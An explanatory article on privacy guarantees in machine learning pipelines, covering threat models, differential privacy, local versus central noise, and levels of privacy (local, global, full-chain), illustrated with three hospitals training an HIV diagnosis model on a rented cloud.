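# Privacy guarantees across a machine learning pipeline: local, global and full-chain privacy when third parties do the computing

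## The pipeline, its parties and the adversaries

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a model until its outputs fit a set of training data, and people then apply the model to new cases. The training data are often personal, such as medical records, and the organisation that holds them often lacks the computers to train a large model and rents them from a company such as Amazon or Google. Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train and use models without exposing the people in the data. Its methods range from adding random noise to computing on encrypted data, and each protects the data from some parties but not others. To judge a method, one therefore needs to know who the parties are and what each one handles.

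### Four stages and three roles

*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Xu, Baracaldo and Joshi, 2021) divides the pipeline into four stages. In data preparation, someone collects and cleans the records. In training and evaluation, an algorithm fits the model and its makers measure how well it performs. Deployment puts the finished model where it will run. In the serving stage, people submit new cases to the model and receive predictions.

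These stages involve three roles. The data owner supplies the training data, the compute provider owns the machines, and the model user wants predictions for new cases. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a clinic that submits a patient's test results to a model is both a model user and the data owner of that query.

A data owner can train the whole model on its own machines, train a partial model there and let someone merge it with the partial models of others, or send its data to a compute provider for training. After training, the model user either receives a copy of the model or sends queries to a machine that somebody else runs. A user with a copy can test the model in private as often as it likes. If the model is served remotely, the host can limit the number of queries, but it also sees every query.

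Training and serving share most of their arithmetic. A simple linear model predicts ŷ = w·x + b, where x holds a patient's measurements and w and b are the parameters. Training computes this prediction for each record, compares it with the true answer y, adjusts w and b slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A method that can protect the computation in training can therefore usually protect it in serving too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Xu and colleagues found that most systems based on advanced encryption protected only serving, because training a neural network that way was too slow.

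### Three hospitals and a rented cloud

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each hold 10,000 records of people who took an HIV test. Each record contains the patient's age, symptoms, laboratory values and test result. The hospitals want a model that helps diagnose HIV, so they upload their records to a rented cloud, where the provider's machines train it. The model stays in the cloud, and outside clinics send in a new patient's values and get back an estimated probability of infection. With no protection, the parties see the following.

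| Party | During training | Once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | Its own records, and those of the other two if they share a storage account | The model, if the contract gives the hospitals a copy |
| Compute provider | All 30,000 records with their test results, every intermediate value, the finished parameters | Every clinic's queries and the answers |
| Each clinic | Nothing | Its own queries and the answers, or all the parameters if it receives a copy |
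| Eavesdropper on the network | Every upload | Every query and answer |

The clinics' row carries a privacy risk that is easy to miss. The model's parameters depend on the records, so an attacker can use its answers to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This attack is called membership inference.

### What ordinary encryption leaves open

Encryption in transit protects the hospitals' records from an eavesdropper, and encryption in storage protects them from someone who steals a disk. Neither keeps the records from the provider, because ordinary training needs the data in readable form. For the linear model with a squared error, a single record moves w in proportion to (w·x + b − y)·x, so the machine needs the actual values of x and y. A standard cipher such as AES turns those values into what looks like random digits, and arithmetic on those digits yields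 nothing useful. Xu and colleagues rule out AES and its predecessor DES for training on encrypted data for this reason. Special ciphers do permit arithmetic, but they require considerably more computation. Usually, the provider's machines decrypt the records before training starts and keep them readable in memory while the job runs.

European regulators also distinguish between storing encrypted data and processing readable data. In its recommendations on sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2021), accepts strong encryption as an effective safeguard for backups held by a foreign host. One condition is that the keys stay with the exporter, or with an entity the exporter trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection. Mondaq's *EDPB Releases Recommendations for Supplementary Measures for Transfers of Personal Data*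 reported that the board's 2020 draft listed cloud processing that needs readable data among the cases where the available measures do not give sufficient protection. The board worried more that a government might compel a provider than that the provider might be dishonest. Its example is section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can oblige a company to turn over data in its possession and possibly the keys.

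Even if the records were hidden from the provider, the clinics could still learn about them by querying the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that a model can leak its training data to the people who query it, even when cryptography kept the data confidential throughout training.

### Trust domains and threat models

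A trust domain is the part of the pipeline that one party controls and where it can see everything unprotected. Xu and colleagues distinguish the domains of the data owner, the third-party compute provider and the model user. The hospital example has more than three, because hospital A has no automatic right to read hospital B's records and every clinic is its own domain. An intruder who breaks into the provider's machines, or a court that can give the provider orders, can see whatever the provider can see. Privacy questions arise where data enter a domain that the data owner does not fully trust.

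The owner specifies how much it distrusts the other side in a threat model, a statement of who the adversary is, what it can see and do, and with whom it may collude. NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the hospital example, a clinic that can only send queries is limited to black-box attacks. A clinic with a copy of the model knows all the parameters but not the training data. Its attack falls between black-box and white-box, because a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system.

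Cryptographers also classify adversaries by how they behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. The cloud provider is semi-honest if it runs the training job as instructed while one of its engineers reads patient records from the server's memory. The hospitals would not notice, because the model they get back is correct.

A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. The provider could alter the training code so that the model memorises whole records, then query the model later to recover them. A malicious hospital could upload records of invented patients. A covert adversary falls between semi-honest and malicious, because it cheats only if it expects to escape detection. A cloud company that wants to protect its reputation may be closer to this type than to the other two.

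Colluding parties can learn private data by pooling what they see, even if they all follow the protocol. Suppose the hospitals use a protocol that reveals only their combined number of positive patients, 410. Hospital B had 150 and hospital C had 120. Neither can work out hospital A's figure alone, but together they can subtract their own numbers from the total and get 140. A threat model therefore has to state how many parties may collude, and which ones, because a protocol that is secure against any single curious hospital can fail against two.

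### Differential privacy

The clinics have to receive something that depends on the patients' records, or the model would be worthless to them. What the hospitals can do is limit how much any one patient affects it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turns that limit into a definition. It applies to a mechanism M, meaning a randomised computation on a dataset, for instance a training run that adds noise. In the form that Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) give in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

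Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adjacent datasets differ by one person's record. For example, D might be the hospitals' 30,000 records and D′ the same records without those of one patient, Anna. M(D) is the trained model, and S can be any set of models, such as those that predict a high probability of HIV from Anna's exact laboratory values. The probabilities come only from the randomness inside M. The number ε, zero or more, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. When ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output cannot depend on the data, and a larger ε loosens the limit. The number δ allows a small excess over the limit set by ε. Because the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, the ratio has a lower bound as well as an upper bound when δ = 0.

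By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies an observer's odds that Anna's record was in the data by the ratio of the output's probability with her record to its probability without it. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, that ratio lies between 1/e and e, or about 0.37 and 2.72. An observer who began at 50% ends between 27% and 73%, and one who began at 10% ends between 4% and 23%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves that the largest possible shift from any starting point is (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), or about 24 percentage points at ε = 1. Larger values of ε give much weaker protection. At ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%, as the privacy blogger Ted calculates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*.

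These bounds hold even against an observer who already knows every record except Anna's. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) described precisely what such side information can add, including for mechanisms with δ above zero.

The common description of δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails is close but wrong. For a release with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ and an observer who starts at 50%, Kazan and colleagues can show that the observer's belief stays between 48% and 52% with at least 99% probability, well below the 99.99999% that the common description suggests. A large δ is also dangerous. A mechanism that published each record in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. At δ = 1/30,000 it would expose one of the hospitals' patients on average, so practitioners set δ far below one divided by the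 number of records.

HIV is also a hard case for the definition because it passes between people. If Anna's partner is in the data, his record is evidence about her that remains even when hers is removed. Kazan and colleagues cite contagious disease as a case where treating records as independent may be unreasonable. For k records together, the exponent grows to kε, so for a couple at ε = 1, the range of beliefs an observer can reach from even odds widens to between 12% and 88%. The same doubling applies to a patient with records at two of the hospitals, unless the hospitals count by person rather than by record. It also applies if the observer already knows that Anna is in the data and wants her test result, since changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another.

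Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the population. If the model shows that a certain blood pattern is associated with HIV, anyone with that pattern comes under suspicion, including people who never visited the three hospitals. Fioretto and colleagues do not count this as a privacy violation, because the person would have faced the same harm without contributing any data.

Two properties make the definition useful across a pipeline. The first is immunity to post-processing, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on the output of M without going back to the records. This holds because, for any function g of the output, "g's result lies in S" is the same event as "M's output lies in the set of values that g sends into S", and the original inequality already covers that set. A clinic with a copy of a differentially private model can compress it, query it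 a million times or compare it with public registers, and the same ε and δ apply. But if a hospital trains the model further on the same patients' records, that counts as a new release.

Each new release adds to the privacy loss. If two mechanisms with independent randomness run on the same data, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the bounds on the probability ratios multiply to e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This is basic composition, and δ adds in the same way. This is why people speak of a privacy budget. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) likens ε to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system, with each part becoming more accurate the more it receives. If the hospitals release a model at ε = 1, retrain it on the same patients at ε = 1 and publish a table of statistics at ε = 0.5, the total is 2.5, and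 an observer who started at 50% could reach 92%. The sum is an upper limit, and often a loose one. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 add up to 10, but a tighter theorem that Kazan and colleagues quote gives about 6.3 if the hospitals accept a δ of one in a million.

The definition covers only the output of M. Whoever runs M has access to D itself, so if the hospitals leave the noisy training to the cloud provider, the clinics receive a protected model but the provider still sees all 30,000 records.

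## Levels of privacy guarantee and the trust each one needs

Calling a system privacy-preserving means little unless you say which party it protects against and which stage it covers. Xu and colleagues proposed six levels of guarantee for this purpose, from none to full privacy. Other researchers divide the problem differently, and some use the same terms for different things.

### Objects and pipelines

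Xu and colleagues distinguish guarantees about an object, either the data or the model, from guarantees about the whole pipeline. A system has data-oriented privacy if an adversary cannot learn private information directly from the training or query data, or link such information to a specific person. It has model-oriented privacy if an adversary cannot derive any private information from the model "by querying it a number of times".

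For example, the hospitals could make their table k-anonymous by blurring details such as age until every patient looks the same as at least k − 1 others. K-anonymity is a property of the table, so it holds wherever the table goes. Likewise, a model can be differentially private whoever holds it. But a patient who hears that the finished model is differentially private still doesn't know who read her record during training. Xu and colleagues argue that answering this requires marking the boundaries where data pass from one party's domain to another's, and stating how far the data owner trusts each party. In their example, the owner fully trusts its own machines, partly trusts the rented ones and does not trust the model's users.

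### The six levels

With no guarantee, the hospitals upload raw records to the provider, whether or not it deserves their trust, and nobody applies any protection.

Global model privacy protects the training data once the model is in use. The hospitals train the model themselves or give their raw records to a provider they trust, and the protection limits what the clinics can learn about the training data from the model. Xu and colleagues call leakage through the model statistical, because a model is a statistical abstraction of its data. Such leakage can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, what a typical member of a class looks like, or general properties of the dataset.

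Under vanilla local privacy, the hospitals keep the raw records and send out only data derived from them. They can send records with the sensitive details removed or hidden by noise, or updates to a model that each hospital has trained on its own machines. Merging such updates on a central server is called federated learning. The provider can read everything the hospitals send.

Primary local privacy also protects the updates from a curious provider. One way to do this is secure aggregation, a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many contributions but no single one. This protection matters because updates can reveal a lot about the data behind them. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enhancing the Privacy of Federated Learning with Sketching*, a linear model's update from one record is a multiple of that record's values, so sending the update may amount to sending the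 record.

Enhanced local privacy offers the same protection against a provider that the hospitals do not trust at all. Full privacy, also called full-chain privacy, combines local and global privacy so that every stage has some protection.

The table applies the levels to the hospitals. It takes a "curious" provider to be semi-honest and a "totally untrusted" one to be malicious.

| Level | What the provider receives | Semi-honest provider | Malicious provider | Clinics |
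|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 30,000 raw records | Reads every record | Reads every record and can tamper with training | Can attack an unprotected model |
| Global | Raw records, unless the hospitals train the model themselves | Reads every record it receives | Reads every record and can leave out the protection | Learn only a limited amount about any patient |
| Vanilla local | Altered records or readable updates | Reads them and can try to infer the originals | Can also manipulate training to extract more | No promise |
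| Primary local | Protected updates | Cannot read any one hospital's update | No promise | No promise |
| Enhanced local | Protected updates | Cannot read any one hospital's update | Cannot read one even by breaking the protocol | No promise |
| Full | Depends on the local level | Same as the local level | Same as the local level | Learn only a limited amount about any patient |

A higher row is not always safer, because global privacy protects against the clinics, while the three local levels protect against the provider. If the hospitals trained on encrypted data without adding noise, they could reach enhanced local privacy, but the model would be essentially the same as before and the clinics could attack it just as easily.

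### Where the levels blur

Xu and colleagues describe the provider's behaviour inconsistently. At the vanilla level, the owner does not share raw data directly with "other honest entities". At the primary level, the updates need protection from "curious" providers, but the paper then calls its examples, such as a training server in a rented cloud, "honest". The most plausible reading is that the provider is honest at the vanilla level, semi-honest at the primary level and malicious at the enhanced level.

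Even on that reading, no level's definition specifies how many parties may collude. A protocol that reveals only the hospitals' combined number of positive patients could qualify for primary local privacy, because the provider never sees a single hospital's number. Yet hospitals B and C can together work out hospital A's number.

The vanilla level also groups together two protections of very different strength. If the hospitals add enough noise to each record to make the upload differentially private, the privacy bound holds against any provider, even a malicious one, because the provider receives only the noisy records and cannot undo the noise by further processing. With plain federated learning, the provider receives exact updates, so there is no bound.

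For this reason, Usynin, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust*, object to calling plain federated learning private. They say that it preserves governance, which is the owner's control over where the data are and who has access, while encryption provides secrecy, which means that only the owner sees the data. They define privacy as control over how much anyone can learn about an individual, and they would not call a system privacy-preserving if it offered only federated learning or only encryption. These terms are better for making promises to patients, who would expect a "privacy guarantee" to mean more than that their records stayed on site. Liu and colleagues had also been more careful in their earlier five-level scale for federated learning, where they call the level that plain federated learning reaches "raw data protection".

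Full privacy has the same weakness, because Xu and colleagues do not say which level of local privacy it requires. Under a literal reading of their definition, a system could claim full privacy even if its server reads every update, as long as the finished model is differentially private.

The levels also don't specify whether the provider may see the finished model. With secure aggregation, the server usually learns the merged model and can then attack it just as a clinic with a copy could. Liu and colleagues do address this in their top level, the "holy grail", where third parties see neither the updates nor the finished model, and participants receive only predictions.

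### The meanings of "global"

In the literature on differential privacy (DP), "global" often means "central". *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) contrasts global DP, which adds noise to the output of an algorithm run on everyone's data, with local DP, which adds noise to each person's own data. Global DP in this sense needs a trusted party, often called the curator, to hold the raw data. Xu and colleagues instead use "global" for the stage of the pipeline where people use the finished model.

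Global and local privacy have further meanings in research on federated learning. According to *Federated Learning* (2019), global privacy hides the updates from every untrusted third party except the central server, and local privacy hides them from the server as well. Liu and colleagues use both terms the same way. But in *EIFL*, Liao, Li and Wang (2026) use "global model privacy" to mean that the server cannot see the merged model.

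Central DP and global privacy, as Xu and colleagues define it, are the same if the hospitals give all their records to a trusted provider, which adds noise during training and releases only the model. They differ if the provider trains an ordinary model and limits each clinic to 100 queries. Xu and colleagues count query limits as a way to protect the model, but these limits do not make it differentially private.

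If the hospitals use local DP, nobody outside them holds raw data, and the clinics are still limited in what they can learn. Suppose that replacing Anna's record with any other changes the probability of each possible noisy version by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise in the other 29,999 records is independent of hers, so the same limit applies to the whole upload, and to the model, which is computed from that upload alone. A local DP guarantee therefore implies a central one, as *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) notes. The reverse is false, because central DP does not limit what the curator sees. However, local DP usually reduces accuracy much more than central DP does.

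The clearest terms are "central DP" when a trusted party holds the raw data and "global privacy" when the guarantee concerns the model's users. The difference matters to patients as well as specialists. *Models Matter*, a study of how to explain differential privacy to people whose data is used, argues that existing explanations fail to set accurate expectations, because what people should expect depends on whether the system is local or central. A patient who reads only that differential privacy protects her data cannot tell whether the cloud provider has her HIV test result.

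### Inputs, outputs and the clinic's query

The UN (2023) handbook on privacy-preserving computation for national statistics offices avoids the word "global" and distinguishes input parties, who supply data, computing parties, who process them, and result parties, who receive the results. Input privacy means that the computing party cannot access or derive any input, and cannot see intermediate values or results unless someone has chosen to disclose them. Output privacy means that the published results contain no identifiable input data beyond what the input parties allow. In one example, shops supply their prices to a statistics office that calculates economic statistics, and they need input privacy to keep their price lists from competitors.

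These roles describe a single computation, so they apply separately to training and to later queries in the hospitals' pipeline. During training, the hospitals are the input parties, the provider is the computing party and the clinics are the result parties. When a clinic later submits a patient's laboratory values, it is both an input party and the result party. Input privacy at this stage means that the provider sees neither the query nor the answer.

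Xu and colleagues' levels don't cover this second computation. Their definition of data-oriented privacy mentions query data, but they wrote the levels from the perspective of the training data's owner. A system could therefore qualify for full privacy even if the provider could read every clinic's queries. The clinics need a separate guarantee, and noise is a poor way to provide it. Xu and colleagues note that methods that alter the data before training are typically incompatible with private prediction, which needs accurate values for one patient. Random errors can average out over 30,000 training records, but not in a single query.

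"Output privacy" also has more than one meaning. Liao and colleagues use it to mean that the server cannot learn the merged model. In their system, the server computes only an intermediate result, and the data owners finish the calculation. In the UN's terms, hiding a result from the computing party is part of input privacy. Hiding the result this way does not stop someone who receives the model from inferring facts about the training data.

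In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) add three requirements to input and output privacy. They call the overall goal structured transparency, in which a system enforces rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. They illustrate the requirements with a letter, and the table extends the example to the hospitals.

| Requirement | In the letter | For the hospitals |
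|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the contents from the postal service | The provider cannot read the records |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | The clinics cannot infer a patient's record from the model |
| Input verification | A signature shows who wrote it | Each hospital can check that the others' records are genuine |
| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | The hospitals can check that the provider ran the agreed training code |
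| Flow governance | It travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | The provider cannot open the model to insurers on its own |

Policy enforcement, as described in the UN's handbook, is similar to flow governance. It gives input parties technical control over which computations may run and who may receive the results, so they depend less on confidentiality agreements.

Xu and colleagues' levels do not include verification, but some of the levels depend on it. If the provider adds the noise that gives the clinics' model its global privacy, hospitals that cannot check the training run have to trust that the provider added it. Verification can also conflict with privacy, since records are harder to check when nobody else is allowed to read them.

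Trask and colleagues describe three problems that make information hard to control. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can reuse it, so a clinic with its own copy of the model can use that copy however it likes. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others. For example, a driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows their other details. The recursive oversight problem is that supervisors need supervision. If the hospitals hire an auditor to inspect the provider's work, the auditor may see the records too.

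A simpler approach is to separate how the parties compute a result from what the result reveals. Encryption and similar tools limit who sees the records and intermediate values, while differential privacy limits what the result reveals. Suppose the hospitals use a perfectly secure protocol to average a laboratory value over all patients aged 97, and there is only one such patient. Nobody learns anything except the average, but the average is that patient's exact value. Fioretto and colleagues describe differential privacy as complementary to data security techniques.

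### Why a useful model always reveals something

Xu and colleagues define model-oriented privacy as requiring that an adversary cannot derive any private information from the model. No useful model can meet that standard literally. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar standard for statistical databases, under which access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) proved that this standard cannot be met in general.

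Her example is a database that gives women's average height by nationality. If exact heights are secret and an adversary has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, the adversary can look up the average and work out Gross's height. The remark would have revealed relatively little without the database. The adversary can learn Gross's height this way whether or not she is in the database.

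The general proof uses a similar trick, which also works on the hospitals' model. Suppose the clinics cannot predict whether the model will put a certain made-up patient's risk above or below 50%, and both are equally likely whatever Anna's status. Let r be 1 if the risk is above 50% and 0 if it is below. Let y be 1 if Anna is HIV-positive and 0 if she is not. Someone who knows r and y tells a clinic only whether they are equal. This hint alone reveals nothing about Anna's status, because r hides y as a random key would. But the clinic can query the model to learn r, then deduce her status.

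The theorem extends this to secrets of any length by extracting a longer key from many of the database's answers. Dwork and Naor (2010) show in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that adding noise doesn't help either, because the adversary can recover the same key from slightly different answers, as long as they are close enough to the truth. They write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption doesn't have this problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas a model's legitimate user can also be the attacker.

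A clinic might never be given such a strange hint, and Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". But even if such leaks are rare, the theorem rules out an absolute privacy guarantee, because the hospitals cannot know everything the clinics might already have heard.

Differential privacy gives a relative guarantee instead. The clinic with the hint may still learn Anna's status from a differentially private model, but it would probably have learned it from a model trained without her record too. Dwork and Naor give the example of an insurer that consults the database before deciding whether to cover someone. If Anna's chance of rejection is 10% without her record in the data, including her record raises it to at most about 11% at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

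A workable definition of model-oriented privacy would therefore specify ε and δ and make "a number of times" precise. The exact number of queries is crucial if a query limit is the only protection, but it does not affect the guarantee if the model's parameters are differentially private.

Some companies may still make absolute promises. NIST gives the example of a software vendor that guarantees no one in a database can be re-identified. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) to help organisations assess such claims.

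### Specifying the adversary

Xu and colleagues' levels are informal and don't include a test that a system could pass or fail. Cryptographers often define security as a game between an adversary and a challenger. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the games that researchers use for leaks of training data. In one version of membership inference, the challenger draws a training set from a population, then flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record from that set or draw a new one from the same population. It trains the model and gives the adversary the model, the record, the training algorithm and the population's distribution. The adversary has to guess how the coin landed.

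The adversary's advantage is twice its probability of guessing correctly, minus one. Pure guessing gives 0, being right 60% of the time gives 0.2, and a perfect attack gives 1. Differential privacy limits this advantage: at ε = 1 and δ = 0, an adversary trying to tell which of two adjacent datasets the challenger used can be right at most about 73% of the time, which is an advantage of about 0.46.

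Writing down such a game requires specifying details that a phrase like "protects against membership inference" leaves open, such as whether the adversary has a copy of the model or can only query it. The game measures the average patient's risk if the challenger picks the record at random, but the worst case, such as a patient with very unusual laboratory values, if the adversary picks it. An attack can do little better than chance on average and still work reliably on a few people. For membership inference alone, Salem and colleagues found variants of the game different enough that the choice between them could substantially change the results. Their games cover only leaks of training data, so the clinics' queries would need separate games.

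*Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) makes the trust assumptions precise by representing each party as a point and drawing a line between two parties that are willing to share their data with each other. If all the parties with no line to any given party pool everything they see, the result must still be differentially private with respect to that party's data. This requirement is central DP when every user has a line only to one central analyst, and local DP when there are no lines.

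Many arrangements fall in between. Suppose hospital A trusts hospitals B and C with its number of positive patients, and hospital C also trusts the provider. Hospital A's trust in C does not extend to the provider, so the combined information that the provider and the clinics see must still protect hospital A's number. A stricter version of the definition holds even if up to t of a party's trusted neighbours are compromised. It therefore specifies a limit on collusion, which Xu and colleagues' levels do not, although Ghazi and colleagues develop algorithms mainly for sums, a building block of training.

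A single pipeline can also give different guarantees against different observers. For example, the provider might see noisy intermediate values at ε = 4, while the clinics see only the finished model, at ε = 1. Both guarantees might require that the provider not collude with too many of the data owners, and weaker guarantees might apply if it does.

Since any of these assumptions can fail, some researchers in federated learning recommend "privacy in depth", which, like defence in depth in network security, aims to prevent the failure of one protection from exposing everything. For example, the hospitals could use secure multiparty computation, in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read alone, and run a server inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor. Privacy might then survive if one protection failed, but not if both did. If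 the hospitals relied only on a trusted execution environment and sent it their raw records, one hardware flaw could expose all 30,000 patients. Sending only model updates would limit the damage.

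## Adding noise before data leave their owner

Central differential privacy leaves the provider with all 30,000 records. Under local differential privacy (local DP), each data owner runs the randomised mechanism itself and sends only the result. A mechanism R is ε-locally private if, for any two values x and x′ that the owner might hold and any set S of possible reports,

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S].

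The inequality holds whatever the recipient knows or does, even if the provider colludes with every clinic or hands its disks to a court. Anna still has to trust the device or program that adds the noise.

### Randomised response

Randomised response, the oldest local method, predates differential privacy by four decades. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version that uses coin flips. Suppose a survey asks Anna whether she is HIV-positive. She flips a coin in secret and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore gives her true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and nobody can tell whether a "yes" came from her or from the coin.

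More generally, let each person give the true answer with probability p > 1/2 and the false one with probability 1 − p. Anna reports "yes" with probability p if she is positive and 1 − p if she is not, a ratio of p/(1 − p). For "no", the ratio is the inverse. These are the only possible reports, so the method satisfies ε-local DP with e^ε = p/(1 − p). The two coins give ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. For a chosen ε, p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

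The survey can still estimate how many people are positive. Suppose n people answer, T of them are really positive and Y say "yes". On average,

E[Y] = pT + (1 − p)(n − T).

Solving for T gives the estimate

T̂ = (Y − (1 − p)n)/(2p − 1),

whose average is exactly T, so it is unbiased. Each answer has variance p(1 − p) whether the truth is yes or no, and the coins are independent, so Y has variance np(1 − p). Dividing by 2p − 1 gives

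Var(T̂) = np(1 − p)/(2p − 1)² = n·e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

Hospital A has 10,000 patients, of whom 140 are positive. With the two coins, it can expect 105 true and 2,465 false "yes" answers, a total of 2,570, from which the formula recovers 140. But the estimate has a standard deviation of 87, so the hospital could easily get 50 or 230 instead. Anna is well protected, because a "yes" raises the probability that she is positive only from 1.4% to about 4.1%.

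### Local and central noise compared

A trusted party that holds the true answers can publish the count with far less noise. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is exp(−|y|/λ)/(2λ), with λ = 1/ε. Changing one person's answer shifts the count by 1, which changes the density of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise has variance 2λ², so its standard deviation is √2/ε however many people take part. The table compares the two methods at ε = 1.

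| People | Standard deviation, randomised response | As a share of all people | Standard deviation, Laplace noise from a trusted party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96 | 0.96% | 1.4 |
| 30,000 | 166 | 0.55% | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 960 | 0.10% | 1.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 9,595 | 0.01% | 1.4 |

The local error grows with √n, while the central error stays constant. The local error still shrinks as a share of the population, so the method suits a company with a hundred million users better than it suits three hospitals.

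No local method can close the gap. Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2011), in *Distributed Private Data Analysis*, proved that if each person sends a single message, any ε-locally private count has error at least of order √n/ε. Roughly, each message must leave the recipient unsure about the sender's data, and because these uncertainties are independent, their variances add. Several rounds of questions help only a little. With ℓ rounds, for ℓ up to √n, the error cannot fall below about √n/ℓ, ignoring logarithmic factors. These bounds assume that the recipient can read each person's messages. Shuffling the reports or splitting the noise among clients can reduce the error, but then privacy depends on someone else's behaviour or on cryptography.

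Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, extended the result from counts to statistical estimation in general. Take two populations P₁ and P₂, and let M₁ and M₂ be the distributions of the private reports they produce. Then

D(M₁‖M₂) + D(M₂‖M₁) ≤ min{4, e^(2ε)} · (e^ε − 1)² · ‖P₁ − P₂‖².

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives for telling two distributions apart. The last factor is the square of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ give to the same event. For small ε, (e^ε − 1)² is close to ε², so each report carries about ε² as much evidence as it otherwise could. Noisy reports from n people therefore give at most about as much evidence as nε² reports without noise, up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.1, the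 hospitals' 30,000 patients would count as around 300.

Duchi and colleagues also showed that Warner's method is optimal, up to constants, for estimating the proportions of several categories. The mean of a laboratory value can be harder to estimate. If the hospitals know only that the value's variance is at most 1, and not its range, the squared error shrinks like 1/√(nε²) instead of 1/n.

### Training on noisy reports

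Some models are much harder to learn locally than others. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) proved that local algorithms can learn exactly what can be learned from approximate population averages, without seeing individual examples. Most known noise-tolerant methods need only such averages, but learning parity is an exception. In parity, the label indicates whether a hidden subset of yes/no features contains an odd number of "yes" values. To learn it, local algorithms need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas a trusted party using central DP needs only about 1/ε times as many examples as ordinary training.

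They also found a problem that local algorithms can learn efficiently over several rounds of questions but that takes exponentially many examples if everyone reports only once. This matters for training because the usual methods adjust the model step by step, and each question depends on the previous answers. If each owner uploads one noisy record and disconnects, some models may be impossible to train.

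In step-by-step training, the provider sends out the current parameters, and each patient's device computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to fit that patient's record better. A model with d parameters therefore has d numbers to protect. If each number lies between −1 and 1, replacing one record can change each by up to 2, or 2d in total, so the simplest method adds Laplace noise with λ = 2d/ε to every number. After the provider averages n gradients, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 2√2·d/(ε√n). For 30,000 patients, 100 parameters and ε = 1, that is 1.6, larger than any value the true average could take. If a trusted party added the noise to the sum of the gradients instead, the standard deviation in the average would be 0.009.

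Better local methods exist, but Duchi and colleagues showed that for many d-dimensional problems the effective sample size still falls from n to about nε²/d. At ε = 1, the 30,000 patients would count for about 300 with 100 parameters, and for less than one with a million. If every patient takes part in 100 training steps with a total ε of 1, basic composition leaves ε = 0.01 per step, which cuts the effective sample size at each step by another factor of 10,000.

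Experiments also show that even simple tasks need a lot of data. Erlingsson and colleagues simulated people reporting values drawn from a bell curve at ε = ln 3. With 10,000 reports, the estimate was too noisy to show the curve's shape. The shape began to appear at 100,000 reports, and the estimate matched it closely at a million. For models that several parties train together, *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2018) concluded that local DP adds so much noise to each participant's parameters that the resulting model often performs poorly.

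The hospitals can avoid much of this because their patients already trust them with the records. Each hospital can compute its total and add Laplace noise once for all 10,000 patients. The sum of three such counts has a standard deviation of about 2.4 at ε = 1, compared with 166 if every patient adds noise separately. The provider still sees only noisy totals. The √n penalty grows with the number of parties that add noise, so it is severe for millions of phones but mild for a few institutions.

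### Google, Apple and Microsoft

The largest deployments of local DP collect statistics from consumer devices, where there are enough people for the noise to average out. The main difficulty is that companies want fresh data every day, and repeated answers can reveal the truth. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if Anna answered the coin survey 100 times, flipping new coins each time, and said "yes" 75 times, the chance that her true answer was "no" would be about 10⁻²⁴.

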